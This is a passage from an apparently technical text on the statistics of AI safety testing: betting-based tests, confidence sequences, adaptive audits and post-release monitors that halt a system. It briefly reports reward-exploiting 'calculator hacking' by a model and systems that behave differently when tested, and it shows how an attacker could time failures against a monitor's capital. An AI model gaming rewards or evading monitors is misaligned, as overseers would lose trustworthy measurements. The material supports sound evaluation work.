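Skeptic still has to decide how many tickets to buy. It helps to measure each purchase against the capital at the time. If Skeptic buys λ_i tickets per unit of capital before run i, the run multiplies the capital by 1 + λ_i(y_i − p0). After n runs,

K_n = (1 + λ_1(y_1 − p0)) × (1 + λ_2(y_2 − p0)) × … × (1 + λ_n(y_n − p0)).

Skeptic may base λ_i on anything known before run i. Skeptic's capital can't go below zero, so λ_i must lie between −1/(1 − p0) and 1/p0, or about −1.01 and 100 for a price of 1%. When testing the claim that the failure rate is at most 1%, Skeptic can only buy, so λ_i lies between 0 and 100.

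Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2022) prove in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* that this product can produce, with some choice of the λ_i, any process that starts at 1, never goes negative and is fair whenever each outcome has mean p0 given the past. Ville's inequality holds for every choice the rules allow, so the chance of refuting a true claim is at most 5% however well or badly Skeptic bets. Skeptic's skill has a large effect on how soon a false claim is refuted.

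### Betting on a suspected rate

Suppose the developer claims a failure rate of at most 1% and the system really fails on 5% of runs. Staking everything on failure (λ = 100) multiplies Skeptic's expected capital by 5 on each run, but Skeptic is bankrupt after two runs with probability 99.75%. Since each run multiplies the capital by some factor, a better aim is to maximize the average growth of its logarithm. Gamblers call this Kelly betting, after a 1956 paper by John Kelly.

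Ramdas and colleagues give the solution for a single suspected rate q. Skeptic should let each run multiply the capital by the likelihood ratio, meaning the probability of the outcome at rate q divided by its probability at rate p0. For q = 5% and p0 = 1%, a failure multiplies the capital by 0.05/0.01 = 5 and a success multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The bet that does this is

λ = (q − p0) / (p0(1 − p0)), which is about 4.04.

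So Skeptic spends about 4% of the capital on each run. The table shows how this bet performs over a record with failures on runs 10, 40, 60 and 80.

| Failure on run | Capital just before | Capital just after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 3.45 |
| 40 | 1.04 | 5.22 |
| 60 | 2.38 | 11.9 |
| 80 | 5.44 | 27.2 |

The capital passes 20 on run 80, which refutes the claim at the 5% level. Because λ never changes, the winnings are evidence against the average cap as well as the per-run cap.

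At a true rate of 5%, the logarithm of the capital grows on average by 0.05 × ln 5 + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.99), or about 0.0413 per run. Reaching 20 requires growth of ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 73 runs at that rate. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) proves that this kind of figure, ln(1/α) divided by the best growth rate, is the lowest possible average time to refutation when runs are independent and the failure rate is constant. The bet above takes somewhat longer because its capital can cross 20 only on a failure, which multiplies it by 5, so the capital finishes somewhere between 20 and 100. The average time is therefore between 73 and 112 runs.

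When the true failure rate is in doubt, it is better to guess q too low than too high. The 5% bet loses money in the long run whenever the true rate is below about 2.5%. If the system fails on 2% of runs, twice the developer's claimed limit, Skeptic's capital still shrinks towards zero. A bet on a rate of 2% would refute the claim in about 765 runs. It also works if the true rate is 5%, although it takes about 120 runs instead of the 73 needed by the 5% bet.

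Shafer mentions a common compromise, fractional Kelly betting, which risks only part of what the Kelly formula recommends. Halving the 5% bet, to λ = 2.02, raises the number of runs needed at a true failure rate of 5% only from 73 to about 84. At a true rate of 2%, the capital grows slowly instead of shrinking steadily.

A constant λ also amounts to a bet on a suspected failure rate, which can be found by solving the formula above for the rate. With λ = 2, for example, Skeptic is implicitly betting on a rate of 2.98%. Someone with no idea of the true rate can set λ by deciding what fraction of the capital to lose on each clean run (2% for λ = 2), while someone who has seen similar systems fail can start from a suspected rate and calculate λ.

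### Spreading the money, or learning as the runs come in

A tester who cannot settle on one rate can divide the capital among several. Suppose Skeptic puts a third on each of 2%, 5% and 20%, and runs each bet as a separate account. No account can go below zero, so the total is always at least a third of what the best bet would have produced with all the capital. If the true rate is 5%, the 5% account has to multiply its starting capital by 60 instead of 20 to bring the total to 20 on its own, which takes about 27 more runs. All the accounts use constant bets, so the winnings still count as evidence against the average cap.

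Orabona and Jun (2021), in *Tight Concentrations and Confidence Sequences from the Regret of Universal Portfolio*, split the money among all fixed betting fractions. They borrow this method from an investment strategy by the information theorist Thomas Cover. They measure its performance by its regret, which is the logarithm of the best fixed fraction's capital minus the logarithm of the method's capital. The bounds on regret need no assumption about how the outcomes arise.

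For outcomes of 0 and 1, one such bound has a short proof. Suppose Skeptic can both buy and sell, and spreads the money evenly over all suspected rates from 0 to 1. If n runs contain k failures, this mixture gives the exact sequence of outcomes a probability of 1/((n + 1)C), where C is the number of ways to place k failures among n runs. No single rate can give that sequence a probability above 1/C. The mixture therefore ends with at least 1/(n + 1) of the capital that Skeptic would have had by betting on the best single rate, chosen with hindsight.

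That guarantee holds against any adversary, but an even spread works poorly when failures are rare. On the record in the table, an even spread leaves Skeptic with about 1.7 instead of 27.2, because most of the money goes on rates such as 40% or 70%. A sensible mixture puts most of its weight on rates slightly above the claimed rate, and none below it if Skeptic may only buy.

The remaining approach is to estimate the rate from past runs and bet on the latest estimate. For example, Skeptic can use (1 + failures so far)/(20 + runs so far), which starts at 5%. If the estimate falls to 1% or lower, Skeptic stops buying until it rises above 1%. This approach is closely related to a mixture. Betting on the estimate from Laplace's rule, (1 + failures)/(2 + runs), gives exactly the same capital as the even spread. Orabona and Jun found that Ville had described a bettor who follows Laplace's rule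 in his 1939 thesis, more than 30 years before the method appeared in coding theory.

The next table compares the bets on the record with four failures, and on 80 runs with none.

| Bet against "at most 1%" | Capital after 80 runs, 4 failures | Capital after 80 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fraction, λ = 2 | 17.0 | 0.20 |
| Likelihood ratio, suspected rate 5% | 27.2 | 0.04 |
| Equal thirds on 2%, 5% and 20% | 11.5 | 0.16 |
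| Re-estimated rate, starting at 5% | 11.4 | 0.43 |

The likelihood ratio does best on the first record because its guess of 5% exactly matches the 4 failures in 80 runs, so no constant bet could have made more. It does badly when a system behaves well at first. After 300 clean runs the 5% bet has about four millionths of its capital left, and even a dramatic rise in failures would take a long time to bring it back to 20. The re-estimating bettor stops betting after 80 clean runs and keeps its remaining 0.43, but it is also slow to start again. If failures begin after 300 clean runs, at least three must occur before its estimate climbs above 1% and it resumes betting.

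Durand and Wintenberger (2025), in *Power comparison of sequential testing by betting procedures*, analyse bets that an optimisation algorithm updates after each outcome. They prove that such bets can refute a false hypothesis in finite time even if the outcomes drift back towards agreeing with it, as long as the average discrepancy does not fade too quickly. If it fades like 1/n, the capital may never reach the threshold. This can happen when the total number of extra failures is limited, for example when a system has a bad first day and then fails at exactly the claimed rate.

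Re-estimation also causes a problem for claims about averages, because the argument that protects a true average cap no longer applies in general when λ changes with the record. A tester who wants to refute an average cap should therefore prefer a constant bet or a mixture of constant bets.

### Betting against a deadline

Most testers have a limited number of runs, so the best bet depends on how many remain. Suppose Skeptic has a capital of 2, needs to reach 20, and has one run left. The 5% bet isn't enough, because a failure would raise the capital only to 10. Buying about 9.1 tickets per unit of capital would raise it to 20 if the run fails and lose 9% of it if the run succeeds.

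Taga, Oymak and Shekhar (2026), in *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing*, study this problem for independent observations. They show that when Skeptic is roughly on schedule and many runs remain, straying far from the Kelly bet for much of the time is a mistake. Skeptic can do better by betting more aggressively when behind and less aggressively when ahead. They also trained a neural network to choose the bets, and it beat earlier methods in their experiments with short deadlines. The 5% limit on false refutations still holds under all these strategies, because each bet depends only on the past.

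### Turning the bet round

A developer who wants evidence of safety can use the bet on success from the previous section. At a failure price of 1%, its capital passes 20 after 299 runs without a failure. Winning the bet refutes the claim that the failure probability was at least 1% on every run.

Strictly, that shows only that some run had a failure probability below 1%. A system could fail 2% of the time on odd-numbered runs and never on even-numbered ones. Its average failure rate would be about 1%, but the bet wouldn't rule it out, because its even-numbered runs are perfectly safe. Yet it would have only a 4.8% chance of getting through 299 runs without a failure, so the clean record is evidence against this system too. Showing that requires a different argument.

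Let F_n be the number of failures in the first n runs and R_n the sum of the conditional failure probabilities, r_1 + … + r_n. The r_s may vary and may depend on the past in any way. Choose a positive number θ before the test begins. The quantity e^(−θy_s) is 1 if run s succeeds and e^(−θ) if it fails, so its expected value given the past is

1 − r_s(1 − e^(−θ)), which is at most e^(−r_s(1 − e^(−θ)))

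because 1 − x is never more than e^(−x). Dividing e^(−θy_s) by the right-hand side gives a factor whose expected value is at most 1. Multiplying these factors over all runs gives

M_n = exp((1 − e^(−θ))R_n − θF_n).

This process starts at 1, never goes negative and never rises on average, whatever has happened so far. Mathematicians call it a supermartingale, and Ville's inequality applies to it just as it does to Skeptic's capital. With probability at least 95%, M_n never reaches 20, and therefore, for every n at once,

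R_n < (ln 20 + θF_n) / (1 − e^(−θ)).

If there are no failures, a very large θ works best. The bound becomes R_n < ln 20, or about 3.0, so the average failure probability over the n runs is below about 3/n. This matches the rule of 3, but it doesn't require independent runs, a constant failure rate, or a stopping point fixed in advance. Showing that the average is below 1% takes 300 clean runs, compared with 299 under those assumptions.

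Freedman (1973), in *Another Note on the Borel-Cantelli Lemma and the Strong Law*, showed that for dependent variables between 0 and 1, the total is very unlikely to be low when the sum of the conditional expectations is high. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a general form of this inequality, which yields the bound above when the variables are −θy_s.

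A very large θ gives no bound after a single failure, so a tester who expects some failures should choose a smaller θ. The table gives the 95% upper bound on R_n, and dividing that bound by n bounds the average. The last column shows the conventional bound for rare failures, which requires a constant rate, independent runs and a number of runs fixed in advance.

| Failures seen | Very large θ | θ = 2 | θ = 1 | Conventional bound |
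|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| 1 | none | 5.8 | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| 3 | none | 10.4 | 9.5 | 7.8 |
| 10 | none | 26.6 | 20.6 | 17.0 |

Choosing θ after counting the failures would invalidate the guarantee, but the tester can average two versions of M_n with equal weight, one with a very large θ and one with θ = 1. The bound is then about 3.4/n if there are no failures and about 7.4/n if there is one.

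A matching result bounds how many failures are likely if the claim is true. *The Multiplicative Version of Azuma's Inequality, with an Application to Contention Analysis* (2021) considers an adversary who chooses the distribution of each outcome after seeing the earlier ones, subject to a limit on their total expected value. This suits a developer who promises only that the average will be at most 1% by the end of the year. For 10,000 runs, the theorem shows that the probability of 127 or more failures is at most 5%. The threshold of 127 is close to the exact figure of about 117 under a per-run cap, and much tighter than the limit of 345 in the previous section.

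The clean-run bound applies only to the average failure probability over the runs that took place, and does not limit the failure probability of the next run. Suppose a system is certain to succeed on its first 3,000 runs and certain to fail on the next, because an attacker has found a working prompt by then. After 3,000 runs, the bound correctly puts the average failure probability below 0.1%, but r_3001 is 1.

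The 95% also describes the method, not any one result. A system with a 5% chance of failing on each run has about a 4.6% chance of completing 60 runs without a failure, and a tester who sees this happen will falsely report that the failure rate is below a bound of just under 5%.

### The rates not yet refuted

Large capital is strong evidence that a claim is wrong, but it doesn't measure how wrong the claim is. If a developer claims that a system fails on at most 1% of runs and the true rate is 1.1%, the best constant bet against the claim needs about 61,000 runs for its capital to reach 20. After a million runs, its capital is typically around 10^21. That is overwhelming evidence against the claim, even though the true rate is only a tenth of a percentage point above the claimed limit.

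To measure the size of the error, a tester can play a separate game against each possible rate m between 0 and 1, as Waudby-Smith and Ramdas describe. The tester starts each game with 1, bets that m is wrong, and crosses m off if the capital in that game reaches 20. The game for the true rate is fair, so the chance of ever crossing that rate off is at most 5%, even though the tester doesn't know which game it is. The sets of rates that remain after each run form a confidence sequence. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) defines this as a sequence of sets that, with a stated probability, contains the quantity of interest at every time simultaneously. An ordinary confidence interval has this guarantee only at one sample size fixed beforehand.

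Using the record with four failures, the tester can play a separate game against each cap below 5%, betting on a suspected rate of 5% in each. By run 80, the tester's capital has reached 20 in every game against a cap of up to about 1.1%. The tester can therefore reject the developer's claim of 1% and any other claimed cap up to about 1.1%.

Playing a game for each m assumes that there is a single fixed rate. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas relax this slightly by allowing an adversary who sees the bets and chooses each outcome's distribution, as long as the mean stays the same. This gives the adversary some choice when the outcome is something like the severity of a harm, but none when a run can only fail or succeed, because the mean then determines the distribution. A useful confidence sequence for a system under attack has to track the average of the r_s rather than a single fixed rate.

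The supermartingale M_n already provides the upper end. Replacing −θ by θ in the same argument gives a lower end, and allowing each end an error of 2.5% changes ln 20 to ln 40:

R_n > (θF_n − ln 40) / (e^θ − 1).

With θ = ln 5 for the lower end and θ = 1 for the upper, 4 failures in 80 runs put the average failure probability between about 0.9% and 15%. The conventional interval is about 1.4% to 12.3%, so allowing testing to stop at any time and the failure rates to vary makes the interval about a third wider.

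A single θ works well only for a limited number of runs. With θ = 1, the upper end can never fall below 1.58 times the observed failure rate, however many runs there are. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* notes that bounds of the same form remain valid but do not shrink to zero width. Mixing over many values of θ fixes this.

Chugg and Ramdas (2025), in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*, give an explicit formula for a confidence sequence for the average of conditional means, which may drift and depend on the past. They observe that most earlier methods required a single shared mean, although means drift in many applications. The interval is centred on the observed average, and its width shrinks roughly like the square root of (log n)/n. In simulations, it was the tightest explicit formula they found for averages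 that move, up to about a million observations. The interval is less suited to rare failures. For independent runs with a constant 1% failure rate, their formula for the limiting width implies an interval about 2.7 times as wide as one that uses the true variance, because a failure is so far from the average.

Although an excluded value stays excluded when the failure rate is constant, a moving average may later reach a value that was correctly excluded earlier. For example, a system that averages 5% over its first 80 runs may average 1% over its first 800. A tester who is tracking an average must therefore report the current interval, not the overlap of all the intervals so far.

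### Misreading the capital

Shafer's rules for testing by betting exclude several tempting ways of reporting the result, and the bets above show how much difference they make.

The score is the tester's current capital, even if the capital was higher earlier. Suppose the capital is 27.2 after run 80, and the tester keeps betting through 60 clean runs. The capital falls to 2.3, so the score is 2.3. A rule to stop betting once the capital passed 20 would have kept the score at 27.2.

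A tester can also leave out losing bets without noticing, by choosing the suspected rate after looking at the record. If the first run fails, a bet on a rate of 100% would have multiplied the capital by 100. Picking that bet afterwards amounts to opening an account for every rate and reporting only the winner. The mixture avoids this problem because it funds every account from the starting capital.

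A tester who wants several bets must set aside the capital for all of them beforehand. If the tester instead adds money after losses, dividing the final capital by the total put in does not correct for it. Suppose a bettor stakes 1 on heads with a fair coin, puts in a fresh 1 after each loss, and stops after a win. The bettor always finishes with 2. The total put in is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Dividing 2 by these totals gives an average score of 2 × ln 2, or about 1.39, but the average for a fair coin should be at most 1.

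Combining results from different teams raises a similar problem. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define an e-value as a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. The final capital of a bet that started with 1 is an e-value. The average of two such capitals is also an e-value, however the tests depend on each other. If one team finishes with 5 and another with 4, they can always report the average, 4.5. They can multiply their results and report 20 only if the second team's tickets were still fairly priced given everything the first team had seen. This condition fails if both teams sent the same prompts to a model that always gives the same answers, because multiplying would then count each failure twice.

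## Testing before release when the tester picks the cases

Testers rarely draw inputs at random before a release. They try a few cases, look at what failed, and then choose more cases where the system seems weak. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it changes what the results can prove. Testers may also have few results to work with. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that guides for practitioners often recommend only 10 to 50 cases.

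### Why chosen cases do not give an average

Suppose a system fails on 1% of ordinary requests, and most of the failures concern children's drug doses. A tester who suspects this writes 50 requests about children's doses, and the system fails on 30 of them. No correction can turn this 60% failure rate into an estimate of the 1% rate, because nobody knows how much more likely the tester was than an ordinary user to write each request. The previous section's upper bound on the average of the r_t still holds, but that average is over the tester's 50 requests.

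Testing on cases the tester picks can still show that a failure is possible, which Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof". But even when testers state what their prompts should represent, the prompts may not represent it. Researchers in one study wrote ten prompts to represent forbidden political uses of OpenAI's models, and Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the rules for only one of the ten.

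Automated searches do not give an average failure rate either. *CART* (2026) describes a red-teaming tool that uses each result to choose the next test. The tool found more failures than replaying a fixed set of prompts on every system where the comparison was possible. The paper's conclusion states that these results "do not estimate failure rates in real deployment".

Chosen prompts can even be a poor guide to whether failures will become more or less common. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, studied prompts that had made earlier OpenAI models misbehave. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, these prompts correctly predicted the direction of change 54% of the time, compared with 92% for a representative sample of recent conversations.

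### The model's hypothesis

Chosen cases can still show that a system has a weak spot. Zhou and colleagues start from what they call the model's hypothesis, that the model meets a target on every sufficiently common subgroup of inputs. In most of their experiments, this means that the model fails no more than 15% of the time on any subgroup that makes up at least 5% of inputs. The hypothesis is much weaker than a 1% cap on every run. It allows any failure rate on a subgroup below the 5% threshold, provided that no larger subgroup containing it misses the target.

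The test is a betting game in which the auditor plays Skeptic. Before each case, the auditor names a subgroup and buys failure tickets at the target rate, here 0.15. A case is then drawn at random from the subgroup, in proportion to how common each case is in use. If the hypothesis is true, the failure probability is at most 0.15 in every subgroup the auditor may name, so a ticket never costs less than its expected payoff. Ville's inequality therefore applies even if the auditor picks subgroups on a hunch.

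The random draw is essential. Suppose 0.5% of inputs always fail and the rest never do. A subgroup must make up at least 5% of inputs, so even one containing all the bad inputs would fail at most 10% of the time, and the hypothesis is true. But a tester who found the bad inputs and submitted them one by one would see only failures and wrongly refute it.

### The auditor's hypothesis

If the auditor's capital never reaches 20, the system may be sound or the auditor may have searched badly. To declare that a system has passed, Zhou and colleagues therefore need to refute a different hypothesis, the auditor's, which is that by case m the search will settle permanently on subgroups that miss the target. The auditor fixes m in advance as a budget.

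No valid test can refute this hypothesis before case m, except with the 5% probability of error it allows. A search that has found nothing in 39 cases may still find a failure on the 40th, and the record of the first 39 would be the same either way. The auditor therefore waits until case m to start betting on success.

| | Model's hypothesis | Auditor's hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Every common subgroup meets the target | By case m, the search settles on subgroups that miss it |
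| Bet against it | On failure, from the first case | On success, from case m |
| Meaning of a capital of 20 | A weak subgroup exists | The system has passed this audit |

The two hypotheses cannot both be true, because a search cannot settle on a weak subgroup if none exists. The auditor can therefore run both bets with a threshold of 20 and still have at most a 5% chance of refuting a true hypothesis.

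However, both hypotheses are false when a weak subgroup exists and the search misses it. A pass then correctly describes the search, even though the system is bad.

Zhou and colleagues prove that a strong enough search closes this gap. They call a search asymptotically consistent if it eventually settles on weak subgroups, meaning ones that miss the target, whenever any exist. A search can settle on a weak subgroup only if one exists, so as m grows without limit, the auditor's hypothesis is true exactly when the model's is false, and passing the audit means that there is no weak subgroup. Random sampling can be asymptotically consistent if the auditor also trains a predictor of the system's scores and the predictor converges to the truth.

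The theorem gives no minimum value for m. If a subgroup makes up 5% of inputs, 40 random cases include only two from it on average, and there is about a 13% chance that they include none.

Kaur gives a way to measure the strength of a finite search. Suppose a search finds a failure in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 runs without a failure to provide as much evidence that a failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if a search finds failures in 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones, finding nothing lowers the odds by only a third. Someone still has to estimate the two percentages, perhaps by planting weaknesses in copies of a system. Real weaknesses may be harder to find than planted ones, though.

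### The bets and the experiments

The simplest bet is the likelihood-ratio bet on a fixed suspected failure rate. With a target of 15% and a suspected rate of 40%, each failure multiplies the capital by 2.67 and each success by 0.71. If the auditor already knows of a subgroup that fails 40% of the time, the capital takes about 16 cases to reach 20. A test this small can be conclusive because the gap between 15% and 40% is wide, whereas refuting a 1% cap took about 765 runs when the true rate was 2%.

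An auditor who has to search for the weakness loses money while searching. Suppose the search takes 40 cases, on which the system fails 10% of the time. An auditor who bets on a 40% failure rate throughout has about 0.02% of the capital left when the search succeeds, and needs about 47 extra cases to make up the loss. Zhou and colleagues therefore also try dividing the capital among accounts that start betting at different times. With 50 equal accounts, the one that starts when the search succeeds still has its full fiftieth of the capital, so the auditor needs only about 21 extra cases. In another variation, the auditor re-estimates the suspected rate as results come in.

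Zhou and colleagues tested these methods on 448 graduate-level science questions, using simulated answers. The simulated system was at least 85% accurate in biology and physics. In chemistry, the faulty versions ranged from 25–40% accuracy in the worst to 60–77% in the mildest, and a sound version scored 92–96%. The adaptive auditor did not know the subject labels. It trained small neural networks to predict from a question's text whether the system would get it wrong. Each audit could use up to 250 cases, with m = 40.

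None of the 100 audits run with each method on the sound version reported a weak subgroup. By the rule of 3, this puts each method's false-alarm rate below about 3%, within the 5% that the theory allows. When a weakness existed, an auditor who knew where it was could refute the model's hypothesis in as few as 15 to 25 cases. Auditors who had to search for it did less well, and the best of them combined the re-estimated rate with staggered starts.

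Auditors who followed a fixed plan, such as sampling every subject equally, often passed faulty systems. These passes do not count as errors, because the plans had not focused on the weak subgroup. Zhou and colleagues warn that people may mistake such passes for evidence of robustness. The adaptive auditors needed many more cases to pass the sound system, because they kept seeking out its hardest questions.

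Another experiment audited a real AI system that extracts information from hospital notes, such as patients' housing and substance use. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time, above the target of 83%, so it would have passed a test of its average. But agreement was below 83% in 11 of the 28 categories, and only 58% in the worst. Over 40 repeated audits, the same combination of bets detected the problem more often than every other auditor except one that already knew of a weak category.

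The weakness covered a large share of the cases in both experiments. Chemistry made up 42% of the questions, and the 11 weak categories made up 39% of the comparisons with human readers. This probably helps explain why changing m to 10 or 70 made little difference on the science questions. A weakness near the 5% minimum would be much harder to find.

### What the guarantee assumes

Zhou and colleagues assume that scores are independent and identically distributed given the input, which means that nothing that happens during the audit changes how the system responds to a particular case. This assumption is false if the system remembers earlier cases, the developer patches it midway, or it behaves differently after detecting a test.

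Refuting the model's hypothesis doesn't really need this assumption. The developer can instead claim that, after any history, a random case from any common subgroup fails with probability at most 0.15. The same bets test that claim, even if the system changes during the audit. Passing an audit depends more on the assumption, because even a good search may miss a weakness that moves around.

The auditor must also know that each subgroup is common enough, and must draw cases from it as they would occur in use. This is difficult when the auditor writes the cases or asks a language model to generate them. As Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, the result then applies to the generator's version of the inputs. A subgroup on which the system does poorly may make up less than 5% of real use, and a system may pass because the generator didn't produce the cases it would fail.

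The experiment with the science questions does not quite follow the rule about random draws. According to the appendix, the auditor usually took the question with the lowest predicted accuracy and then removed it from the pool. This could not cause excess false alarms in the simulation, because the sound version had at least an 85% chance of answering each question correctly. If a real system almost always failed on a few questions, the same practice could lead the auditor to reject a true hypothesis, as the tester did with the 0.5% of bad inputs.

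### Choosing benchmark questions and keeping the average

A tester who wants an average can still choose questions adaptively, provided that the final choice is random and the tester knows the probabilities. Suppose a bank has N questions, and let y_j be 1 if the system fails question j and 0 if it does not. The tester makes a guess g_j at each y_j, draws question j with probability π_j, and calculates

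Z = (average of all the guesses) + (y_j − g_j)/(Nπ_j).

Question j comes up with probability π_j, so it contributes (y_j − g_j)/N to the expected value of the last term. Adding these contributions over the whole bank gives the true failure rate minus the average guess. The expected value of Z is therefore the true failure rate, however bad the guesses are. The guesses and probabilities may change after every answer, as long as every question always has some chance of being selected.

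*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) bases the guesses on how earlier models did on the same questions. In tests on about 2,200 models, this method needed up to five times fewer questions than uniform sampling for the same precision, and its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. But the guarantee is approximate and holds only if the number of questions is fixed in advance. Wu and colleagues calculate that one standard exact method would give an interval of plus or minus 1.57 after 1,200 questions, which is useless because accuracy always lies between 0 and 1.

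Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, let the tester stop at any time by betting on Z. The bettor's capital can never fall below zero, which limits the size of each bet. Suppose the tester is almost sure that the system will pass a question, so g_j = 0.01, and draws it at a tenth of the uniform rate. If the system fails, Z jumps to about 9.9. Someone betting that the failure rate is low must be able to cover that loss, so each bet can be only about a tenth as large as under uniform sampling. The smaller bets slow the test even if such a failure never happens. In their simulations, no selection rule was always best, and uniform sampling was often competitive.

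Because of this problem, a more accurate predictor can increase the number of human labels needed. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) considers a developer who wants to know whether an update has made a model more accurate, less accurate or neither. An AI judge guesses the outcome for each prompt, and people check the answers to selected prompts. The usual selection rule minimises the variance of the estimate, so it rarely picks prompts on which the judge is confident. In the paper's experiments, this rule needed more human labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. To allow larger bets, the paper's method instead gives each prompt a minimum chance of selection, in proportion to how much too high the judge's guess could turn out to be. It needed fewer labels in total than any alternative tested, and its chance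 of a wrong decision stays below the chosen level no matter when labelling stops.

A Bayesian tester can choose which prompts to repeat without weighting the results. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) start with a prior distribution for each prompt's pass rate and repeat the prompt that they expect to reduce uncertainty most. On two benchmarks for AI agents, they needed 43–44% fewer outputs to estimate how many prompts had a pass rate above a threshold. They gained little on a benchmark of harmful requests, because the model treated nearly all of them the same way. Their conclusions depend on the priors and on treating prompts as independent, whereas the betting methods limit the error rate even when the tester's guesses are wrong.

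### From the test to later use

All of this evidence comes from completed rounds, and Reality can choose any outcome in the next one. If the developer still sells failure tickets at 0.01, the upper probability of failure on the next run is 0.01, regardless of the test record. If nobody sells tickets after release, the upper probability is 1, and the game puts no limit on later failures.

A test result does carry over if the tester draws the test cases at random from the cases the system will later handle. Suppose a company plans to run a system once on each of 100,000 archived documents, and the timing has no effect on whether it fails. If 3,000 randomly chosen documents produce no failures, the company can conclude with 95% confidence that the system would fail on no more than about 100 documents in the archive. The conclusion holds even if an adversary wrote every document, as long as the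 adversary finished before the draw.

In most deployments, users have not yet written the prompts the system will receive, so a large sample is not enough. Kaur adds that the test inputs must represent those in deployment, and that the system must be robust to prompts beyond those in the test.

Williams and colleagues measured how well one realistic method meets these conditions. They took recent ChatGPT conversations, generated the next response with a newer model before its release, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those after release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 of calculator hacking, a way of exploiting flaws in a model's training rewards. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the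 real product, such as imperfect imitation of the model's tools, rather than from changes in what users asked.

A tester could allow for errors of this size by widening the bound. A limit of 0.1% before release would become 0.5%, or 2.1% to cover the worst of the GPT-5.4 errors. That margin is extrapolated from a few releases and based on ordinary ChatGPT traffic, so it gives little protection against someone determined to defeat a particular model. Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that if observation stops at release, no statistical test can by itself bound the failures that an adaptive adversary causes afterward. The bets therefore have to continue while the system is in use.

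## Monitoring in use with the power to stop

After release, a monitor can play Skeptic, scoring each run as it happens and betting on the next. Betting alone does not prevent harm. The law of large numbers that Vovk and colleagues prove limits failures only as long as Skeptic does not get rich, and an attacker has no reason to avoid making Skeptic rich. A halt rule fixed beforehand stops the system when Skeptic's capital reaches a threshold such as 20. If the system is still running, the capital has stayed below 20, which limits how many failures can have occurred.

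### The cap on failures

Suppose the monitor makes the likelihood-ratio bet on a suspected rate q, which is higher than the claimed rate p0. Each failure adds b = ln(q/p0) to the logarithm of the capital, and each success subtracts a = ln((1 − p0)/(1 − q)). If the capital is still below 1/α after n runs with k failures, then

kb − (n − k)a < ln(1/α), and so k < (ln(1/α) + na)/(a + b).

Only a failure can raise the capital to the threshold, and the system stops after that failure has happened. The total is therefore at most one more than the largest whole number that satisfies the inequality.

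The cap follows from arithmetic on the record and involves no probabilities. It holds for every sequence of outcomes, even if attackers know the rule and can see the capital before each run.

With a claimed rate of 1%, a threshold of 20 and 10,000 runs, a monitor that bets on 2% doubles its capital at each failure. The earliest possible halt comes after five failures in a row, when the capital reaches 32. Over the 10,000 runs the inequality gives k < 148.6, so the system can fail at most 149 times, including the failure that triggers the halt. This is 49 more than the 100 expected at the claimed rate. The fixed-fraction bet in the proof of the law of large numbers allowed an excess of about 350 for the same threshold and number of runs.

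If the monitor bets on 1.25% instead, the earliest halt comes after 14 failures in a row, but the cap falls to 126. No other single suspected rate gives a lower cap over 10,000 runs.

Each success costs the 2% bet about 1% of its capital and the 1.25% bet about 0.25%. A long clean stretch therefore leaves the 2% bet with almost no capital, and the system can then fail many times before the capital recovers. For example, 9,851 clean runs followed by 149 straight failures would reach the cap. The 1.25% bet keeps more of its capital, but it gains little from each failure and reacts slowly to a system that is bad from the start.

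The monitor can avoid most of this trade-off by putting half its capital on each rate. Halving the capital delays the halt by about one failure for the 2% bet and about three for the 1.25% bet. The earliest possible halt comes after six failures in a row, and the system can fail at most 129 times in 10,000 runs.

| Runs | Failures at exactly 1% | Cap, betting on 2% | Cap, betting on 1.25% | Cap, half on each |
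|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 6 | 15 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 19 | 25 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 149 | 126 | 129 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,448 | 1,134 | 1,137 |

In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) study models that specify a range of allowed probabilities for each next outcome. The claim that r_t never exceeds p0 is a simple model of this kind. They prove that for any monitor with a limited chance of ever raising a false alarm, some betting monitor has the same limit and raises the alarm no later on every sequence, so a rule that doesn't involve betting has no advantage in stopping sooner. They also prove that the evidence from a suitable mixture of bets eventually grows at least as fast as the evidence from any single bet in the family the mixture covers.

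### Why a single bet fails over a long horizon

In the table, the cap for each single bet grows almost in proportion to the number of runs. Singh analyses a mixture that does better. If the system is to make H runs, the monitor divides its capital equally among H suspected rates, evenly spaced between p0 and 1, and stops the system permanently when the total reaches 1/α. For H of at least 8, every sequence satisfies

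failures − p0 × runs ≤ √(½H(ln(H/α) + ε)) + 1, where ε = (1 − p0)/(4p0).

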